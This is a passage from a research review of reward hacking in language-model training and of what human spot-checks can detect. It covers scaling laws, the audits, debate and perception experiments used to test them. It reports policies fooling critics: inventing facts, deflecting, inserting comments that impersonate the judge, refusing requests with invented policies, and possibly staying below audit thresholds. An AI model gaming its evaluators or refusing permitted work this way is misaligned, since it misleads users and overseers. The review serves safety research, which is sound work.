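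Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold reward from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

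Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Part of the gap can arise without any particular exploit. Suppose the critic's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell-shaped distributions. Choosing answers with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the real share of any gain is

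$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality varies four times as much as the noise, 80% of the gain is real, and quality would then keep rising with the score. Because quality fell instead, Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise was less well behaved or that something else also contributed. The curves alone can't show what changed in the text.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the possible gain in true quality is at most

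$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, the limit is 4.2$\sigma$, and allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise it. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 12%. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

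Some imperfect critics don't produce a rise and fall. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if a critic overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answers does no harm.

### Which weaknesses training reaches

A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces and the critic sometimes rewards. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

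$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns 2.3. The more common pattern should win, although the judge is more vulnerable to the other.

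The study tested 14 near-empty answer patterns, such as a lone curly bracket. Because the policy almost never wrote them on its own, the researchers added some to its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. The policy exploited these patterns in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers recorded their prediction of the pattern before training and were right every time.

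Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false success is often the only answer in its GRPO group that earns a reward. A false success on a hard problem affected training about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

The study covered only crude patterns that get a wrong answer accepted. But the same arithmetic suggests that training will find a critic's bias toward certain layouts or wording much more easily than it finds gibberish the critic rewards, because ordinary answers already vary in layout and wording.

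### Gains that the gold reward does not support

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to account for what a policy learns from an ordinary reward model. Economists use "rent" for income that doesn't come from creating anything of value. In the paper, rent is the part of the critic's score that the gold reward doesn't support.

The researchers built policies and reward models from three families of small language models, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. All the reward models learned from the same preference data, to which the three families contributed equally. The reinforcement-learning runs combined Qwen and Llama policies with equally accurate (79.8%) Qwen and Llama critics. Each run had 600 steps, with 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, and used a KL penalty. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models, one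 built on Qwen and one on Llama.

After converting all scores to standard deviations, Wang and colleagues calculated a capture index:

$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

where $\Delta z_p$ is the gain in the critic's score and $\Delta z_g$ is the gain in gold reward. If the critic's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so the gold reward doesn't support 40% of the gain. An index above 1 means that quality fell.

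By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain was not supported by the gold reward. In one run where both the policy and the critic were Qwen models, early training brought real improvement, and the index was only 0.07 at step 50. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Nearly all of the late gain was therefore unsupported, and the index had reached 0.39 by step 600.

To find out which features of an answer produced the unsupported gain, the researchers wrote eight rules that each removed one feature, such as bullet points, disclaimers or lists of outside resources, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then scored the edited answers. They estimated the effect of length separately, from differences between repeated runs. The last two columns of the table give shares of the unsupported gain.

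| Policy | Critic | Gain without gold support | Due to named habits | Associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 6% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 9% | 22% |

Named habits and length together account for at most about half of the unsupported gain, and the two estimates partly overlap. The habits depended on the critic. Formatting alone explained 35% of the unsupported gain when both models were Qwen, but at most 4% under the Llama critic. The combined figure for the habits is lower because removing some of the others had the opposite effect. Formatting also increased during preference training in three series of public models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the habit isn't limited to small experiments.

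### Inventing facts or avoiding questions

The critics also differed in how they scored answers they couldn't check. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 things that don't exist, such as studies, laws and towns, and also asked them 300 ordinary factual questions. An AI judge classified the answers.

| Policy | Critic used in training | Correct on real questions | No answer to real questions | Invented details about fake items |
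|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen critic gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details almost every time. Policies trained against the Llama critic learned to deflect, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

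Both critics also failed to penalize agreement with a user's wrong answer, but the policies' tendency to agree hardly changed during training. Responses that agreed scored about the same as responses that didn't, although their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Because the critics didn't reward agreement either, training did not push the policies toward it.

A reader can understand every word of an invented law but can only discover that it doesn't exist by looking it up. Deflection is easier to see, but a single suggestion to consult a library may seem reasonable, and the problem becomes obvious only to someone who reads many answers.

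### What the rest of the gain may be

At least half of the unsupported gain has no measured explanation, but people may still be able to see what causes it. The rules covered only habits that software could remove without changing anything else, which excluded a confident tone, a preference for certain words, and invented details. The tests with fake items show that policies learned to invent details, but they don't measure how much this raised scores on ordinary prompts.

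The trained policies must have learned something systematic, though it could be hundreds of small preferences instead of one trick. Wang and colleagues measured them on 500 prompts held out from training, and luck with particular answers doesn't carry over to new prompts. Best-of-N does benefit from such luck, because it selects the answers that the critic happened to overrate. It produced capture indices of 0.24 to 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4, with almost none of the rent due to the named habits.

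Predictable wording is one candidate signal that people would find hard to perceive. The reward models overrated text to which their own base model assigned high probability, and readers can't see those probabilities. A policy might therefore raise its score by writing more predictable text. Critics also rated answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too highly, but this bonus existed before training and didn't give policies more to exploit as training went on. Wang and colleagues did not estimate how much of the remaining gain came from predictable wording.

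The gold reward also makes mistakes. Separate AI judges agreed with it on about 85% of pairs, so some of the supposed rent may be real improvement that the gold reward missed. The study didn't test whether human readers could spot any of these habits. Paraphrasing the answers and rescoring them would help, because gains that depend on exact wording should shrink while gains from content should remain.

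### Random checks during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional audits could discourage rent, using a Qwen policy and a Qwen critic. An unaudited answer received the critic's score. With probability $p$, an audit replaced that score with

$$R = z_g - F \cdot \max(0,\ \rho - \tau)$$

where $z_g$ is the gold reward, $\rho$ is the answer's rent, $F$ is the size of the fine, and $\tau$ is a tolerance that 10% of the starting policy's answers exceeded. The researchers kept $p \times F$ at 1, so that rare audits carried large fines and frequent audits small ones. If an answer has a gold reward of 1 and exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, for instance, its reward after an audit is −1.5 when $F$ is 5 and −24 when $F$ is 50.

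Two AI judges then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy.

| Training | Answers audited | Win rate over starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare audits, large fines | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Medium | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent audits, small fines | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
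| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two critics | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. The researchers attribute part of this to steadier training, because a few answers dominate each update when fines are rare and huge.

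Targeted audits checked an answer when the Qwen critic scored it far higher than a critic from another model family did. They worked well, but no better per audit than random ones. Each thousand targeted audits added 0.26 percentage points to the win rate, compared with 0.28 for random audits. Targeting also needed more audits as the policy changed. Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the two critics came to disagree more often, and the share rose to 8.2%.

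The policy might also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, as taxpayers sometimes do when declaring income. In a narrow band below the threshold, there were 3.7% more answers than expected with targeted audits and 0.1% more with random ones. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the policy was avoiding the threshold.

The length penalty cut answers from an average of 424 tokens to 152, but the judges rated them worse. Training on the lower score of two critics from different families also lowered the win rate, and answers grew to 728 tokens. However, this policy scored slightly higher on the gold reward than the one without audits.

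The auditors and the judges that measured the results were all models, so the experiment shows the value of frequent checks by a better evaluator. A human auditor who couldn't see or verify what the critic rewarded would give an exploitative answer a good mark, which would not trigger a fine.

### Tricks that fool the stronger judge too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an exploit that a gold reward misses. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller AI judges to imitate its scores. They then trained chatbots against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty.

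Judges that gave a score directly produced the familiar pattern, in which their own scores rose while the gold judge's fell. Chatbots trained against judges that reasoned before scoring got very high ratings from the gold judge, but they did so by learning to refuse requests. They claimed that a request broke the usage policy, invented a policy to match, and added an assessment that praised the refusal as appropriate.

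This fooled the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. Liu and colleagues had added a rule to the judges' prompt against answers designed to get high scores. Anyone who asked for a story and got a refusal would see the failure at once, but the gold reward would still be high.

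### Debate as help for the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, tried giving the judge an assistant with an incentive to find mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

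When the judge alone supplied the reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. The solver also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

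In the debate version, an opponent criticized each solution before the judge decided. If the solver's reward was $r$, the opponent received $1 - r$. One model learned both roles. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two-percentage-point gain, because developers without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

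The opponent pointed out real gaps, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems and, with a weaker judge, to invent quotations. One version of its instructions included confirming correct solutions, but the reward overrode that. In their own summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. In preliminary runs with no length limit on its criticism, the opponent exploited the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may also have stopped the opponent from explaining subtle errors.

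Here the policy exploited the judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side than when it assessed single solutions, although Raina and colleagues had found judges harder to fool with added phrases when they made comparisons. Kenton and colleagues also report that in a concurrent study by other researchers, on an easier dataset, debate raised accuracy but worsened reward hacking. Evidence from mathematics may not carry over to tasks without a definite answer, where a persuasive falsehood is harder to refute.

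### Habits that seem harmless one at a time

Training on writing tasks often produces habits that readers can see but may not suspect. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that a policy trained to write long texts adopted stock openings such as "Early morning" and added needless sophisticated-sounding words, because the reward model scored both highly. It also repeated itself in paraphrase, which is harder to detect than exact repetition. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a policy trained on a conventional reward model appended explanations and self-praise about seven times as long as those from a policy trained with the paper's new method. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy that predicted a computer environment's responses could raise an AI judge's score by inserting self-praise into its predictions.

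Developers can cause the same problem by editing prompts, without training a model. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system did not become more precise at identifying defects.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented case from a widely used product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. A single "goblin" in a metaphor seemed harmless, and the increase did not look alarming at first. Months later, OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

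The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it. Training also spread the habit to responses without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees soon noticed mentions of goblins in that model too.

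People saw these words from the beginning, but to connect them with a reward, OpenAI had to count them across many answers and compare scores for answers with and without them. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to notice, and a similar preference for a common word such as "however" might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Drift into unreadable text

*Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, that was trained to write film reviews and rewarded for positive sentiment. It did well at first, then suddenly began to repeat meaningless text endlessly, a failure that a person would have seen by reading a single late sample. Its reward was nevertheless higher than that of a comparison model that still wrote coherent reviews.

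The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the German researcher Christoph Heilig found OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to pseudo-literary nonsense, even with reasoning enabled. This is evidence of a weakness in these models as judges, but no policy was being trained against them.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) checked trained policies for unreadable text and found little. It used GPT-4o to examine batches of answers for strange punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense, and separately for stock phrases. The Llama models rarely produced strange tokens, but they did use stock openings and closings. Nearly every answer from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately". Many of those answers were truthful, so the opening seems to have been a stylistic shortcut to a high reward. This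 kind of check can miss odd word choices that look normal to GPT-4o.

Unreadable text can also develop without any reward for it. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its private reasoning. A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion of such reasoning, suspects that the style drifted gradually because nothing in training encouraged the model to reason in a human-like way. If so, the strings aren't evidence that a critic rewarded them. Such drift is less likely in answers that a critic scores, if the critic gives nonsense low scores.

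### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty heavily penalizes gibberish. The policies in Wang and colleagues' study moved a long way from their starting models, with a KL divergence of 112 to 261 per answer, but for the Qwen policies this was less than a third of a unit per token. The one-in-a-million gibberish token in the earlier example adds nearly 14 units. At the study's penalty strength of 0.005, an answer with 400 such tokens would lose about 27 standard deviations of reward. Repetition incurs a smaller penalty because language models assign high probability to further repetition once a text has begun to repeat itself.

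The penalty did not stop Wang and colleagues' policies from inventing details in up to 100% of answers about fake items, since an invented law uses ordinary words in an ordinary order. But the penalty may have kept quality from collapsing. In the main runs, the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In single runs with other settings, it fell by 0.067 with a penalty one fifth as strong and by no more than 0.007 with stronger penalties.

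Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The policy stopped moving away from the starting model sooner, but its gold reward at any given distance was no higher. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that the penalty delayed but did not prevent the collapse of a model's answers when the reward was the model's own certainty instead of a separate critic's score.

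Training without the KL penalty doesn't necessarily produce gibberish. Liu and colleagues' chatbots were trained without it and wrote fluent refusals. Zhang and colleagues' search, also without the penalty, reached gibberish by replacing the policy's tokens with unrelated ones. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually also limit how much each update can change the policy, which slows its drift.

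Gradient regularization may be a better restraint than a KL penalty. It discourages solutions where small changes to the policy's weights would sharply change the result. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which tuned several methods separately for each model size, it generally gave better policies than a KL penalty. Its advantage was largest with weak reward models, which are the easiest to exploit.

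## Perception experiments: what people notice in altered images

When researchers call a change to a picture invisible, they often rely on their own impression. Perception experiments test such claims on people who didn't make the pictures. Most of these experiments use pictures that researchers altered one at a time to fool a classifier, so they can show what people see in a given change, but not which changes a generator would learn from a critic.

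### Asking people to find the altered pictures

The most direct test is to ask people whether an image has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) did this with 330 people and photographs of birds. Each participant judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and copies with pixel values changed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps. People did poorly at one and two steps, but they recognized most of the altered pictures at four steps and more than 80% at eight. Even a one-step change cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on this collection of birds from 73.7% to 0.15%.

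The viewers had an advantage because they knew that some pictures were altered and had seen examples. Four in five pictures were altered, so someone who answered "altered" every time would have caught them all. The improvement from one step to eight is therefore better evidence of real detection than the 80% figure.

Whether people notice a change depends on its location as well as its size. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 80 photographs next to altered copies for five seconds and asked 35 people whether the two were identical. When an ordinary attack spread changes over the whole picture, people called the pairs identical less than half the time. When the changes were confined to busy areas, where brightness varies a lot from pixel to pixel, people called the pairs identical more than half the time. Both kinds of change made a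 network choose the wrong class with 99% certainty.

In a test by Göpfert and colleagues, people called an original image and its altered version identical less often than they did two identical images, so some viewers sometimes saw a difference. The team still concluded that people did not perceive the hidden changes. Reviewers of generated pictures have a harder task because they usually have no original for comparison.

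### How forced-choice tests work

In a forced-choice test, viewers must pick one of a fixed set of answers, even if they feel they are guessing. With two answers, someone who perceives nothing relevant will pick the one the experimenters predicted half the time on average. If viewers pick it clearly more than half the time over many choices, the pictures must have influenced them, whether or not anyone can explain how.

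Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue for such tests because people often know more than they can say. Their example is patients with damage to the brain's visual areas who can't say which way a line runs, but may answer correctly when asked to choose between horizontal and vertical.

The method measures influence, which is different from detection. A change influences people if it shifts their answers on average. They detect it if they can report that something is wrong with the picture, and spot-checks depend on such reports. A faint pattern might make a cat look slightly more like a dog to viewers who see nothing unusual. A viewer may also notice speckles all over a picture of a cat and still be sure it shows a cat.

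Forcing viewers to choose a label can also make lucky guesses look like recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore offers a "Cannot tell" button alongside ten category labels, so viewers don't have to guess when a picture is badly degraded.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, immediately followed each picture. People make mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered pictures, which makes small effects of altering a picture easier to measure.

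For the main comparison, the researchers computed changes of up to 32 brightness steps that fooled ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The changes were large enough to notice on the screen.

People could have made more mistakes on altered pictures just because the pictures were lower quality. As a control, the researchers flipped each pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture's content, and it changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Most people made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 people sorting cats from dogs, 16 of 24 sorting spiders from snakes, and 23 of 32 sorting broccoli from cabbage.

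Another condition used slightly larger changes, of up to 40 steps, and both available answers were wrong. For example, someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an airplane altered so that networks classified it as a dog. If the alteration only lowered the picture's quality, people should have chosen the two answers equally often. Instead, they chose the targeted answer more often than chance in all three groups. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

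People were generally not fooled by these pictures when they had no time limit. Reviewers doing spot checks usually have more than 63 milliseconds, so the brief-viewing result is more useful for understanding how vision works than for estimating how often a reviewer would misjudge a picture.

### Guessing the machine's answer

People may also be able to predict a network's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed participants 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They told participants that a machine had labelled the patterns and asked them to choose between its label and a random one. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance.

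Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the 88% counts people, not answers. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. The calculation also counted half of the people with exactly one match. A blindfolded group would therefore have reached

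$$P(\text{two or more matches}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{one match}) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

or 45% of participants "in agreement". On average, participants matched the machine on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in two versions of this experiment matched it on half the pictures, and for 21 of the 48 pictures agreement was no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own tests with ten of the pictures, giving people four labels to choose from for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels fitted the picture's obvious features, the figure fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and people could also choose "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Agreement also depended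 on which pictures were used for the same ten categories, with one set well above chance and another below it.

People were apparently using colour and shape to rule out labels that clearly didn't fit, whereas the network was more than 99% confident in one of 1,000 possible labels. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They also doubted that people could guess the machine's label when an image is altered by tiny adjustments to every pixel. Their participants knew that a machine had given a surprising answer and saw the possible labels, two clues that reviewers who don't know anything is wrong would lack.

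### Small biases with unlimited viewing time

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested fainter changes with no time limit. They also reanalysed the original experiment, which showed pictures briefly, and estimated that aligned patterns caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than flipped ones. But when people had unlimited time to sort cats from dogs, they still misclassified 13.5% of pictures with aligned patterns and 8.9% with flipped ones. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from strong patterns covering up useful details.

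In each of three new experiments, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The researchers used six networks to compute the changes, which were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps per value. Each participant made 96 choices, plus eight easy ones that tested attention. The table uses cats as the example and gives the 95% interval for how far choices shifted from 50% in the direction the networks predicted.

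| Participants | Original photograph | Versions compared | Shift in percentage points | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat | More cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | 3 to 5 | The change may just sharpen or blur the cat |
| 396 | Something else | "Cat" pattern, and the same pattern mirrored | 5 to 7 | The aligned pattern distorts the picture more visibly |
| 389 | Something else | "Cat" pattern and "truck" pattern | 5 to 7 | The question seems nonsensical |

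The comparison of "cat" and "truck" patterns addresses the objections to the other two experiments. The researchers sometimes asked which picture looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People chose differently depending on the question, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or less distorted picture.

Larger changes produced larger shifts, but even the smallest had a reliable effect. At two brightness steps, people in the cat-and-truck experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Even at 16 steps, people still made relatively few errors when they classified altered pictures one at a time.

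Veerabadran and colleagues then compared image changes computed with two kinds of network. Convolutional networks build up their analysis from small neighbouring areas, somewhat as the visual system does. Self-attention networks are less like the visual system because they can compare distant parts of a picture directly. Both kinds of change influenced people, who chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time when the changes came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. This difference may be due to chance. The researchers therefore doubt that people and networks agree because they have a similar structure. They attribute the agreement to complex statistical regularities in natural pictures to which both are sensitive.

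In a direct comparison at 16 steps, people preferred the self-attention version to the convolutional one about 60% to 63% of the time. Shape may be part of the explanation. The self-attention networks relied more on shape than the convolutional ones, and their patterns followed the edges in the photograph more closely. However, people's preferences correlated only weakly (0.16) with the strength of these edges.

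These results suggest that fresh human comparisons meant to remove a hidden signal could reinforce it instead, if the signal slightly influences raters in the same direction as the critic. The experiments don't show that this happens, because participants judged categories such as cats and trucks, not quality. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether similar changes could affect judgments such as how trustworthy a person looks.

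### From pairs to a single picture

A reviewer making one judgment about one picture could not detect a shift of two percentage points. The shift appears only when many choices are averaged, and each of the three experiments collected more than 37,000.

Signal detection theory, a standard model in perception research, gives an idea of how little that judgment reveals. Suppose that a picture makes an impression that varies randomly, and that the pattern shifts the average impression by $d$ standard deviations. If viewers make the best use of their impressions, the share of correct answers is

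$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{single}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $P_{\text{pair}}$ applies to picking the altered picture out of two, and $P_{\text{single}}$ applies to judging one picture when half of all pictures are altered. A result of 52% with pairs corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.07, and so to 51.4% with single pictures.

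Even 51.4% overstates how well a spot-check would work, because it applies to a reviewer who knows which category the pattern favours and is looking for it. A reviewer who sees one normal-looking picture, with no second version to compare and no question about that category, gets almost no warning from a bias this small.

Lepori and Firestone tested listeners on both pairs of clips and single clips, using speech recordings that lacked most of the features people rely on. A speech-recognition system could still transcribe such recordings, but no listener in an earlier study could. The researchers played each clip forwards and backwards. Reversing a clip kept its average pitch and loudness but destroyed the speech.

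Listeners who heard both versions picked the one with speech 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% when the researchers repeated the experiment. Other listeners, who judged one clip at a time, were right 62.2% of the time. The model fits this result well, since it predicts 60% to 65% for single clips.

Listeners also understood some of the words. Given two options, they chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time and the right answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time. When people were earlier asked to transcribe the clips, they seemed to understand nothing. But the listeners who chose between two options knew that the clips might contain hidden English, and they knew from the options what to listen for.

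The text experiment by Alazraki and colleagues tested detection directly, and annotators flagged manipulated answers hardly more often than untouched ones. A forced choice between the two versions might have revealed a small influence, but it wouldn't have helped the annotators find the manipulated answers.

### Changes that move people further

Changes computed with ordinary neural networks may have little effect on people because the networks are poor models of the brain. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) built a model from data on how 22 face-sensitive neurons in a monkey responded to about 1,000 pictures. They used the model's gradients to alter photographs of human faces so that it predicted responses like those to monkey faces.

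People saw each picture for at least a second, without a visual mask, and classified the face as human or monkey. At the largest change tested, the best version of this method led them to answer "monkey" about 64% of the time. Blur, random noise and other untargeted distortions of the same size did so at most 14% of the time. Changes computed with 14 ordinary networks easily fooled those networks but had little effect on people.

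Blending in part of a real human face worked better than the model of neurons for making monkey faces look human and making noise look like a face, with success rates of 77% and 94%. The changes were also clearly visible. Changing people's answers for half of the human faces would take a typical change of about 27 brightness steps per value, compared with about 1.5 for the networks.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, strongly changed how people categorized pictures without recording from any neurons. They showed people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes computed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Changes of the same size computed with an adversarially trained network led people to choose the wrong animal about 90% of the time. Changes aimed at a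 particular animal led people to choose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The typical change in these pictures was about 20 brightness steps per value. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognizing a picture, so the disruption came from the direction of the change. The disruption was largely the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

These results fit the earlier finding that following a robust classifier's gradient adds features people can recognize. That makes an exploit visible, but a reviewer may still not object to it. If a generator is supposed to draw a turtle and the result looks like a bird, a reviewer who knows the prompt will see the mistake, but one who sees only the picture may think it is a good picture of a bird.

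### When people agree with each other but not with a model

Robust classifiers still make mistakes that people would not. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with 1,008 generated pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each picture received ten judgments.

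Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. Their average had to be near 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers being compared. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in making the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

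If one of these classifiers served as a critic, people could recognize some of its mistakes, such as a high "race car" score for a picture that most people call a lion. The researchers searched for pictures that caused disagreement, so the results don't show how often training would produce such pictures.

Slow answers might reveal that a picture is ambiguous even when the answers themselves don't. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used pictures near the boundary between a network's categories and found that response times correlated with uncertainty about the category. Elsayed and colleagues also saw a trend towards slower answers when the correct label was available and a pattern pointed to the wrong one, but only two of their comparisons were statistically significant.

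## What human spot-checks can and cannot catch

A spot-check succeeds only if the sample includes an affected output and the reviewer recognizes it. Reading more outputs helps when affected outputs are rare or the reviewer often misses them, but not when the reviewer can't recognize them at all.

### The chance of at least one catch

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's outputs contains an exploit, and that a reviewer who looks at one of these recognizes it with probability $q$. A randomly chosen output then leads to a catch with probability $pq$. If the $n$ outputs in a sample are independent, all of them pass with probability $(1-pq)^n$, so the chance of at least one catch is

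$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

The table assumes that 5% of outputs are affected.

| Chance of recognizing one, $q$ | Chance of a catch in 100 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
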